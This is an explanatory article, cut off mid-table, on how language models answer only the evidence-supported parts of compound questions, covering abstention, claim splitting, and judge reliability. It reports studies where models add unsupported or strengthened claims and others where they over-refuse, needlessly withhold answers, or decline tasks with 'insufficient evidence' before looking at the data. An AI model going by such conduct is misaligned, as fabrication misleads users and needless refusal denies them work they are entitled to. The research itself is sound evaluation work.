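# Answering Only the Supported Parts of a Question: How Language Model Outputs Are Split, Filtered and Marked as Incomplete

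## What it means to answer part of a question

A partial answer is a response that answers some parts of a question and not others. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to work from a fixed set of documents, which often covers less than the user asked. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design for such systems, a search step finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 because what a model retains from training may be incomplete, outdated or missing (Perez, 2026, *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*).

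Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gives a typical case. A student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires, and whether the student's grade average is high enough. The assistant's material covers the degree and the test score but has nothing on grades. The assistant could answer all three questions and fill the gap with a plausible figure. The models in Mohammadi's tests mostly did this unless told to stay within the material. It could also decline the whole question, but then the student loses two answers that the material supports. Or it could answer on the degree and the test score and leave open whether the grade average is high enough.

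Declining to answer all or part of a question is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes abstention with a number between 0 and 1. A 0 means the system returns its answer as written, a 1 means it declines outright, and anything between is partial abstention. One example of partial abstention is a response that says it doesn't know and then guesses anyway. That would not help the student, who needs a plain answer on two points and a plain refusal on the third. A single number for the whole response doesn't show which parts were answered, so abstention has to be judged part by part.

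### An invented trial

Suppose researchers test a blood pressure drug, A, on 400 adults and report that after 12 weeks it lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 9 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). They also report that they excluded people with kidney disease and did not test a rival drug, B. A user gives the report to a language model and asks whether A works, whether it is safe for people with kidney disease, and whether it is better than B.

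This is a compound question, meaning one that asks for two or more things, whether or not they depend on each other. The model drafts a reply containing six claims. A claim is a short statement from an answer that a person or program can check separately. Research papers also call it an atomic claim, a sub-claim or an atom. Each claim gets a support score, a number that estimates how likely the claim is to be supported or true.

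| | Claim in the draft | Support score | Supported by the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg | 0.95 | Yes |
| c2 | The researchers measured this at 12 weeks | 0.90 | Yes |
| c3 | The trial excluded people with kidney disease | 0.62 | Yes |
| c4 | A is safe for people with kidney disease | 0.40 | No |
| c5 | B lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg | 0.70 | No |
| c6 | A beats B | 0.75 | No |

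The scores are deliberately imperfect. Claim filtering, a technique central to much of this research, deletes every claim that scores at or below some cut-off and joins the rest into an answer. No cut-off produces the right answer from this draft. A cut-off of 0.75 keeps only c1 and c2, so the user never learns about the exclusion, while a cut-off of 0.60 keeps the exclusion but also both claims about B.

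### Supported and true

c5 may well be true. Another trial could have found exactly 6 mmHg for B, and the model could have picked the figure up in training. It is unsupported all the same, because a claim is supported only when the reference material states it or when it follows from that material, and this report contains no measurement of B.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed "Attributable to Identified Sources", a framework for judging statements against a named source rather than against the world. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, express a similar idea as a logical relation in which an output y is correct when the reference knowledge y\* entails it, written y\* ⇒ y. They leave the choice of y\* open, so it can be a single document or everything that a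 web search would find. "Supported" and "true" mean nearly the same thing when y\* is that broad, but they can differ greatly when y\* is one trial report. An empty answer also counts as correct because it contains no claims that y\* could fail to entail, so a useful system has to keep some content as well.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, offer the most careful set of categories. Let D be the document, E the world knowledge outside it (which they assume does not contradict D), and s a sentence from a model's summary. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". Leaving aside sentences with no factual content and sentences with more than one reading, the cases are:

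- *Supported*: D ⊨ s.
- *Contradicting*: D ⊨ not-s.
- *Out-Dependent*: D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.
- *Fabricated*: D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not imply it.

In their example of an Out-Dependent sentence, a news article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary turns this into six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will see a paraphrase, but anyone else has to look up what the jacket means. Across 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% on average fell into this class. Even for GPT-5, a leading model at the time, about 6% of sentences were outright unfaithful. True but unsupported sentences are therefore common enough that a checker needs a way to handle them.

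In the drug example, c5 is Out-Dependent if B does lower pressure by 6 mmHg and Fabricated if nobody has shown that it does. We cannot tell which from the report, which does not contradict c5 either. If c5 were reworded slightly to "the trial found that A beats B", the report would contradict it, because the researchers did not test B.

Evaluators differ on how to treat a claim that is true but unsupported. Perez, who tested whether models answer questions about a city district from a supplied summary of map data, records whether each claim came from the summary or the model's training, and whether it is correct. Both are needed because accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that used the summary from one that ignored it and happened to be right. Mohammadi is stricter and counts an added claim as a fault even when it is true, since the reader can't tell which sentence came from the source.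 The strict rule can penalize useful information, as a doctor choosing between the two drugs would want c5 if it were right. But a system that has only the trial report cannot verify c5, and a reader who believes that the whole reply comes from the report will trust c5 more than is justified.

Changing or dropping a single word can also leave a claim unsupported, even if every other word matches the source. Mohammadi found that models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score is 6.5. This is strengthening, which means restating a source more firmly than it allows.

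### How the parts of a question depend on one another

The effect of a gap on the rest of the answer depends on how the parts of the question are related. Papers use different terms for these relationships. *HANRAG* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "compound" only for questions whose parts are almost independent, and calls a question "complex" when one part depends on the answer to another. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a set of test conversations for retrieval systems, uses "composite" for both, which is closer to the broad sense of "compound question" given above.

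A question is easy to answer in part when its parts are independent. Sun and colleagues give the example of someone asking when the swimmer Michael Phelps was born and when he retired. A system can search for the two dates separately, and if it fails to find one, it can still give the other.

To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", by contrast, the system has to identify the first president before it can look for the successor. *Optimizing Question Semantic Space for Dynamic Retrieval-Augmented Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that marks this dependence in the sub-question itself, as in "Who is the child of the director from #1#?", where #1# stands for the answer to sub-question 1. If the documents do not identify the director, the system cannot use what they contain about the child, even if a passage gives the child's name. If they identify the director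 but not the child, the system can correctly name the director, but the user asked for the child and may have no use for the director's name.

The user's last question, whether A beats B, is a comparison, which is one of the question types in MTRAG. The report gives A's figure, 9 mmHg, but that doesn't answer half the question, because we can't tell whether 9 mmHg is better or worse than B without a figure for B. This is presumably why the draft includes c5, whose 6 mmHg provides the figure that c6 needs for its comparison.

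The last kind of problem is in the question itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if the statement has to be true for the question to have any true answer. If the user had asked "By how much did A beat B in this trial?", the question would have presupposed that the trial compared the two drugs. The trial did not compare them, so the appropriate reply would be a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition. Leaving that part blank would be worse, because the user would still believe that the comparison exists.

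False presuppositions are fairly common in questions. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found them in 25% of the questions they collected from online forums. The share may be lower for chatbots. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, sorted 100 questions from real chatbot conversations by hand and found false presuppositions in about 13%. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi found that even models that write out intermediate reasoning before they reply failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false presuppositions. When the user demanded an article with evidence for the false claim, the failure rate rose to between 37% and 70%.

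Wang and colleagues show why extracting and checking every presupposition can backfire. On questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly judged 96% of the false presuppositions but only 31% of the true ones. Methods that caught more false presuppositions also tended to "correct" users who had said nothing wrong. Once the researchers weighted the results by the 13% estimate, just answering the question performed best. They trace the problem to fact checkers that reject whatever they cannot prove. This is the same confusion of "unsupported" with "false", applied to the user's words instead of the model's. If the user had asked "Since A is safe with kidney disease, what dose should I take?", the report would give no grounds for either accepting or denying the premise.

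### A precise sense of "partial"

Logicians and linguists studied partial answers long before language models existed. In *Semantics of Questions*, Wiśniewski (2015) uses the question "Who likes Mary?" The reply "John likes Mary or Helen likes Mary" "narrows down the space of possibilities" without resolving the question. If John and Helen are the only candidates, there are four possible complete answers: neither, only John, only Helen, or both. The reply rules out "neither" and leaves the other three.

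Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, turn this into a general definition. A question divides all the ways the world could be into non-overlapping groups, one for each complete answer. Call this set of groups Q, and let J be the set of situations that fit what the questioner already knows. The answers still open are the groups in Q that share at least one situation with J. A new piece of information gives a partial answer if adding it to J leaves some of the open answers standing but not all of them. If exactly one is left, the answer is complete. (Groenendijk and Stokhof count complete answers as a special case of partial ones; ordinary usage keeps "partial" for cases where more than one is left.)

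A compound question divides the possibilities by the combinations of answers to its parts. The user's three yes-or-no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Answering yes to all three, as the full draft does, leaves one of them, and declining the whole question leaves all eight. A reply that keeps to the report establishes that A works, which leaves four. If B is the better drug, the full draft rules out the true combination, but the reply that keeps to the report does not. For Groenendijk and Stokhof, a *true* partial answer must not rule out the true answer.

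Under this definition, a yes/no question has no strictly partial answer, because it has only two possible answers and any information about it either settles the question or rules out nothing. For example, c3, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, is supported and worth knowing, but it rules out neither "safe" nor "not safe". It explains why the report has no answer. A program that checks claims only for support will therefore pass c3 without detecting that the user's question about kidney disease is still unanswered.

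Dividing the possibilities into non-overlapping groups does not work for every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a conditional question, "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply that Ann is not coming makes the question moot without settling it as intended, and the 1984 account cannot capture that difference. Inquisitive semantics, a later approach, counts a response as an answer when it resolves the issue the question raises. The two approaches agree on what settles plain yes/no questions, such as the three parts about drug A.

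Groenendijk and Stokhof were unhappy that their theory allowed no partial answers to yes/no questions, because some replies help without ruling anything out. They called these replies indirect answers, meaning information that ties the original question to another one that may be easier to get answered. For example, c1 (A lowers pressure by 9 mmHg) leaves "Does A beat B?" open but ties it to the question of how much B lowers pressure. B's figure alone would not show which drug is better, but it would once the user knows c1, provided that B was measured in similar patients over a similar period.

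## Finding which parts of the question the evidence covers

Before a system can answer only the supported parts of a question, it has to list the parts, look for evidence on each, and label each one covered, partly covered or not covered.

A language model can list the parts of a question. *Search for Coverage* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model break a request into ten varied sub-questions that together cover it and each make sense alone. In the blood pressure question, for example, "is it better than B?" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with "drug A". Ten sub-questions are reasonable for the long reports the prompt is meant for. For a three-part question, ten would include parts the user never asked about, and the system would then find gaps that don't matter to the user.

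The user's wording leaves out some of what an answer needs, such as the figure for B. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that makes the model list the assumptions hidden in a question, the steps towards an answer and any arithmetic the answer requires.

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model judge whether each retrieved document supports an answer, partially supports one, or is irrelevant. They keep the middle category broad because a choice between only useful and useless leads to refusals whenever no single document settles the question. The model judges each document against the whole question. For a compound question, the check has to run separately for each part, since a document can settle one part and be irrelevant to another.

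One simple way to define the labels is to write down the facts that a full answer to the part needs. The part is covered if the evidence supports all of them, partly covered if it supports some, and not covered if it supports none. For drug A this gives:

| Part of the question | Facts a full answer needs | Found in the trial report | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A work? | A's effect on blood pressure | 9 mmHg lower after 12 weeks | Covered |
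| Is A safe for people with kidney disease? | How people with kidney disease fared on A | Nothing, as the trial excluded them | Not covered |
| Is A better than B? | A's effect and B's effect in similar patients | A's effect only | Partly covered |

The first label depends on reading "work" as "lower blood pressure". If the user meant "prevent strokes", the report has nothing on it.

The system can't always give a partial answer to a part of the question that is "partly covered" by the evidence. "Is A better than B?" is a yes/no question, so it has no strictly partial answer under Groenendijk and Stokhof's definition. The system can report the 9 mmHg figure for A but has to leave the comparison open. A part that asks for a list can be partly answered. If the user had asked about side effects and the report gave only the common ones, the system could pass those on and say that the list is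 incomplete.

These labels help with the draft reply from the first section, where no cut-off on the support scores gave the right answer. A system can use them to drop c4 and c6 whatever their scores, because they answer parts that the report doesn't settle. It can also drop c5, because B's effect is the fact it failed to find. Provided the labels are right, a cut-off of 0.60 then leaves c1, c2 and c3, which is what the user should get.

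### One label for the whole question

Joren and colleagues give the question a single label as a whole. They call the context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Incomplete context counts as insufficient. A rater model takes the question and the context and returns 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For the trial report and the three-part question it should return 0, the same as for a blank page. A system that declines to answer whenever the label is 0 would then withhold the one finding the report supports, that A lowers blood pressure.

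The rater's prompt makes the model write out sub-questions and answer them one by one before reducing the result to a single digit, so the rater produces more detailed information than its final output contains. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded score as future work, mainly for ranking documents. That wouldn't help much here, because a score of one third doesn't show which part of the question the evidence covers.

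They also used a cheaper rater that cannot read long contexts, so they split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted the whole context as sufficient if any single chunk was. If the answers to a three-part question are in three different chunks, no chunk is sufficient alone, so this method rates the context insufficient even though it covers all three parts.

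Joren and colleagues built the label for benchmark questions that mostly have one short answer, and it works well on those. Labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. They also advise against abstaining on every question labeled 0, because the leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, as on yes/no questions. For others, the context supplied one step and the model supplied the other from memory. For example, one question asked which sitcom role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played, and the context named the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles.

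When a model gives a correct answer that the context doesn't support, the user can't tell it from a wrong guess. In the human-labelled cases with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly 9.6% of the time, answered incorrectly 40.4% of the time, and abstained on the rest.

### Questions that take two steps

Joren and colleagues' prompt includes a two-step question: in what year did the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* cease to exist? According to the context, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated from 1963 to 2001, so the answer is 2001.

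If either of the two facts is missing, the evidence covers only one of the two steps, and the system should not answer the final question. Without the board's dates, the system has the publisher's name but no year, and without the publisher's name, it has a year but nothing that connects it to the booklet.

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes two ways automatic checkers get this wrong. A common design scores each passage separately for how well it supports a proposed answer, then takes the highest score. A passage that gives the board's closing date can score well for "2001", and taking the maximum hides the missing link. Averaging the scores can instead hide a passage that flatly contradicts the answer among several neutral ones.

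Qiu and colleagues instead feed the scores for all the passages, with measures of coverage and disagreement, into a small classifier that labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficient. They tested it on 4,026 examples made from 900 multi-step questions about Wikipedia, and deleted a necessary fact from some of the examples. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a checker's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaged over the three labels, their classifier scored 0.91, while simply averaging the passage scores got 0.65. A model that read the question, the answer and all the passages together scored 0.89, so most of the gain seems to come from considering the evidence as a whole.

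The result didn't carry over to HaluBench, a collection of ordinary model errors, where the classifier scored 0.33 at catching bad answers, against 0.74 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Noticing that a researcher has removed a fact is evidently a different skill from catching the mistakes models make on their own.

### Scoring each part separately

Mohammadi's pilot, from November 2026, scores each part of a question separately, while most tests in this area give one score per question. It has five scenarios from UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference material for each question: three that cover a single part, one that covers the first and second parts, one that covers the first and third, and one that covers all three. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

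Many of the incomplete versions include details that make an unsupported answer tempting. In one scenario, somebody asks whether they must pay the health surcharge on a UK visa, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material confirms the surcharge and gives family members the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but omits what the payment covers. Nothing in it supports the tempting conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family.

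Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta. Each model answered every case five times because results had varied in earlier tests, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. In those tests, one case came out the same way nine times out of ten, then the opposite way three times out of three six days later.

A judge model, again Haiku 4.5, then gave each part one of six verdicts. The examples here apply them to drug A.

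| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg and keeps it down for years" |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | "I can't tell whether A works" |
| Correct withholding | No | "The report has no figures for B" |
| Unsupported claim | No | "A beats B" |
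| Refusal | Either | "I can't discuss medication" |

An unsupported claim still counts as unsupported when it is hedged, as in "I don't know, but B is usually weaker." Advice is fine unless it states a fact. Saying nothing about a part of the question that the evidence doesn't cover counts as correctly withholding an answer. This rule is lenient, because someone who asks three questions and gets two answers may not notice that one is missing.

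At first, the models received only the material and a line saying they were an advisory assistant. Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say so where it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Both models were evidently able to avoid unsupported claims from the start but had not been told to.

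The instruction made the smaller model, Llama, needlessly withhold answers to 7% of the covered parts, up from 1%, while Haiku 4.5 withheld none.

Once they had the instruction, Haiku 4.5 and Llama rarely added new facts, but they still strengthened the ones they had, often by reducing them to a yes or a no. For example, the material included "many job sites prohibit bots", but the answer to whether the user could run one was a flat "no". A requirement for "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became a requirement for explicit consent. The same could happen with drug A, because "Does A work?" is a yes-or-no question and a bare "yes" leaves out the 12 weeks and the excluded patients.

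### Checking the judge

Estimates of how common strengthening is depend heavily on who is judging. Mohammadi labelled three batches of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first batch, he and the judge agreed on 28 parts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). After he added "answer plus claim" as a verdict, agreement fell to 18 parts and a kappa of 0.45. In the third batch, which used clearer rules and replies written under the instruction, agreement rose only to 20 parts and a kappa of 0.52.

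Most of the later disagreements were about whether a correct answer had added something extra. On rereading, Mohammadi found that the judge had missed three strengthened answers and that he himself had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. Both people and models seem to recognize non-answers easily but struggle to judge whether an answer is slightly inflated.

He then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same replies. Its judgments matched the last batch of hand labels on 22 of 30 parts (kappa 0.61). The table gives unsupported claims as a share of uncovered parts and added claims as a share of covered parts.

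| Model and prompt | Unsupported claims, Haiku judge | Unsupported claims, Sonnet judge | Added claims, Haiku judge | Added claims, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

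The large drop in unsupported claims holds up under both judges, but the reassuring figures for added claims do not. With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, more than one in six covered parts still contained an added claim after the instruction.

The comparison between the two models isn't reliable either, because it changes with the judge. Without the instruction, the Haiku judge rated Haiku 4.5 ahead of Llama by 0.10 in the share of parts handled correctly (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). Under the Sonnet judge the difference was -0.02 (-0.11 to 0.08), so the two models were indistinguishable. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own model's answers, or it may be lenient in general. Mohammadi's data can't separate these explanations.

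A standard metric would have done worse than either judge. RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit for retrieval systems, defines faithfulness as

faithfulness = statements the context supports ÷ all statements in the reply.

RAGAS measures whether a reply stays within its context, so it will usually count an honest remark about what the context lacks as unsupported. For example, a reply with three supported statements about drug A plus "I don't have information on whether A beats B" scores 3/4, because the context contains no such sentence. The reply would get the same score if it claimed "A beats B" instead. Mohammadi ran the metric on 20 of the hand-labelled replies, and every one scored below 1, including the five he considered clean. No threshold separated the good replies from the bad.

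Mohammadi acknowledges the pilot's limits. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels. He tested only two models, neither near the current frontier, and Anthropic made both judges and one of the models they judged. With the instruction, Haiku 4.5 scored so close to perfect that the cases can't distinguish between stronger models.

His design also leaves out the hardest kind of part, which the material half covers. He required the three parts of each question to rest on different knowledge, which would rule out the drug question because the comparison with B reuses A's figure. The pilot therefore mainly shows how models handle parts that the material doesn't cover at all.

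### How far the instruction can be trusted

Larger models follow the same kind of instruction. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. When the prompt contained no facts and no restriction, the models' answers scored an F1 of 0.299, measured here as word overlap with the correct answer. When the prompt still contained no facts but told the models to use only the facts provided, the score fell to 0.035 because they withheld answers they could have given from memory.

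Canedo tried to measure how much the restrictive prompt worsens answers when the right facts are present, but reports the effect as unmeasured. The prompt also imposed a fixed answer format, and changing how the scoring program handled that format reversed the direction of the result.

Incorrect evidence causes more trouble than missing evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked three small models the same questions with good passages, diluted passages, passages that lacked the answer, and a doctored passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one. For instance, a passage about who sang a certain song named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn and was otherwise unchanged.

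When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered 1% or fewer of the questions whose passages lacked the answer, similar to Mohammadi's finding. They answered 41.6% of the questions with a doctored passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%, because the instruction makes them check whether the context contains an answer, and a doctored passage contains one.

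Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. Mohammadi treats the supplied material as authoritative, so a model that repeated a mistake in it would be scored as correct. Setiawan counts any answer to a doctored passage as a failure, even a correct one from memory. Joren and colleagues explicitly allow sufficient context to contain a wrong answer, because a system in use has no answer key.

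Part-level labels also don't show whether a source is correct. If a search turned up a web page with a wrong figure for B, the label for "Is A better than B?" would change from partly covered to covered, and the system would answer confidently.

Setiawan tried a second check, in which the model answers again without any passages and abstains if a confident answer from memory disagrees with the first one. This cut the rate at which models answered from doctored passages to 13.3%, but it also made them abstain on about half of the questions they had answered correctly from good passages. The check would probably do nothing for a new drug trial, because the model would have no confident answer from memory to compare with the report.

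With good passages, even the plain instruction lowered the share of questions these models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. A little over half of the lost answers had been wrong, and the rest had been right. Llama's rate of needless withholding in Mohammadi's pilot, 7%, seems mild next to this, but the two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly.

Models also have difficulty when documents disagree. Mishra and colleagues tested four open models on 736 questions whose retrieved documents agreed, complemented one another, conflicted, were out of date, or contained misinformation. The right response to 128 of the questions was to refuse. They tried prompts of 40, 195 and 1,965 words, the longest with detailed rules for judging documents. Without further training, no model scored above 0.429 on F1 for refusals with any of the prompts, though F1 alone doesn't show whether the models refused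 too much or too little. Versions trained to judge each document before answering scored at least 0.826.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer and altered them or their context to introduce six types of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle. The models had to refuse and name the right reason. A system needs to identify that reason to tell the user what is missing. The best model did both 73.0% of the time with a single document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals on single documents, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

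### What whole-question benchmarks leave out

Abstention benchmarks mostly can't detect partial answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It defines abstention to include replies that answer only some aspects of a question, but its judge returns a single "yes" or "no" for the whole reply. A model that correctly answers whether A works and declines the other two questions can get the same "yes" as a model that only writes "I don't know".

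They found that among models from 2024 and early 2025, larger ones abstained hardly better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, and models sometimes voiced doubts in their reasoning but still gave a firm answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped. *The Yes-Man Syndrome (2026)* tested OpenAI's later GPT 5.4 family on robot instructions paired with images and also found that more reasoning effort made the models abstain less, perhaps because it gave them room to invent a workaround.

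Newer models do better in at least one setting, although some of them now err in the opposite direction. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models use tools to answer questions about satellite images and can always choose "insufficient evidence". On 12 questions where that was the right answer, each asked three times, ten models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only 5.

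Three OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, also chose "insufficient evidence" in 30% to 43% of runs on answerable questions that asked them to recognise something. They typically did so after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image, whereas they made five to ten calls when they answered. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 of these questions on all three attempts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time, which suggests that the evidence for them was available.

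## Splitting a draft into claims and scoring each one

The coverage labels show that c4, c5 and c6 should be removed, but a system can only do that after it splits the draft into claims. It also needs to score each claim, because a draft can make false statements about the parts of the question that the report does cover.

### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made the short claim the usual unit for checking long answers. A sentence is too big a unit because it often contains several claims, only some of which are supported. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported pieces. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that the source supports, which is the same ratio as the RAGAS faithfulness score. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. The draft about drug A has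 three supported claims out of six, so it scores 50%.

FActScore tested three systems on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected an automatic split of each biography into claims, and others checked every claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography from OpenAI's InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The checking cost about $4 per biography, so later work mostly uses models to do it.

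The score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting all three. The reply about drug A doesn't meet the second, since a patient with kidney disease needs to know about the exclusion (c3) far more than about the 12 weeks (c2).

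FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions, so a reply consisting of c1 alone would score 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. Nearly all its claims are supported, but it explains how she lost her place in the succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen.

### From sentences to claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft system that works through an answer sentence by sentence. A language model handles each of its three steps:

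1. *Selection.* The model keeps whatever a source could confirm or refute and cuts the rest, such as opinions. In the Microsoft Copilot answers they studied, 63% of sentences contained a factual claim.
2. *Disambiguation.* If AI has "advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have seen both advances or only one. The model rewrites the sentence if the context settles the question. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
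3. *Decomposition.* The model splits the sentence and adds inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

When a system rebuilds its answer from the claims, as claim filtering does, any detail the splitter misses is lost without being scored. Splitters differ a lot in how much they miss. On 396 Copilot answers, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the text, and together they captured 87.6% of the checkable details. Another splitter, VeriScore, had 99.2% of its claims follow from the text but captured only 56.1% of the details. DnD captured 92.2% of the details, but only 89.1% of its claims followed from the text.

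A splitter that rewrites can also change what the draft claims. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a text claiming that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank. The splitter returned claims that they did *not* found it. Those claims are all true, so a checker would pass them and miss the false sentence. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids such corrections by having the splitter copy claims word for word. But a copied claim keeps its "he" or "it", and the checker then has to work out what the pronoun refers to.

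*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) checks the claims automatically after the split. If a sentence about Albert Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", the program replaces the pronoun with his name. It also requires every name, date and number in the original sentence to appear in at least one claim, because losing one can reverse the verdict.

Recent splitters make few outright mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 splits had problems, and five of those slightly changed the meaning. But even if only 1% of claims were wrong, about a quarter of 30-claim answers would contain at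 least one error, assuming the errors were independent.

### How much context a claim needs

Replacing a pronoun with a name isn't always enough to identify the person a claim is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a generated biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker given only the name "Ann Jansson" can match the claim to evidence about someone else with that name and mark it as supported.

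Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" rules out that mistake. Adding her date of birth and club would go too far, because the checker would then need a page that also confirms those details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore look for the version that makes the meaning unambiguous and is still fully supported by as many documents as possible. They call this version a molecular fact.

The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare claims and 74.7% for molecular ones. A simpler prompt that added context more freely reached 76.2%. However, in a hand-checked sample of 25 claims, 56% of its rewrites included unnecessary detail, compared with 24% of the molecular ones. Even with molecular facts, the checker was right about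 only 38.8% of the unsupported claims, so a filter that relied on it would have let most of them through.

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the prompt, include enough extra detail to make a supported claim fail. For example, "the album was released in 2018" became a claim about a compilation album. The rewritten claim fails if the source gives the year but not the type of album.

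Metropolitansky and Larson object that the molecular method relies on the model's own memory to tell which names are ambiguous, which can introduce new errors. They also doubt that people can tell by reading whether a claim has enough context. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he said it on a podcast about electric vehicles, a search might find him opposing regulation of something else, and the checker would call the claim false. They write the fullest version of each claim, check both versions, and count the missing context as harmful mainly when the verdicts differ. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed this test, slightly more than the other splitters' rate of about 78%.

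### One sentence at three sizes

Suppose the draft had said "A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg after 24 weeks in a trial that excluded people with kidney disease," but the report gives the duration as 12 weeks. The result of checking this sentence depends on how finely the system splits it.

| Size | Claims | Supported? | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | The whole sentence | No | 0% |
| Medium | A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg after 24 weeks | No | 50% |
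| | The trial excluded people with kidney disease | Yes | |
| Small | A lowered systolic pressure | Yes | 75% |
| | The reduction was 9 mmHg | Yes | |
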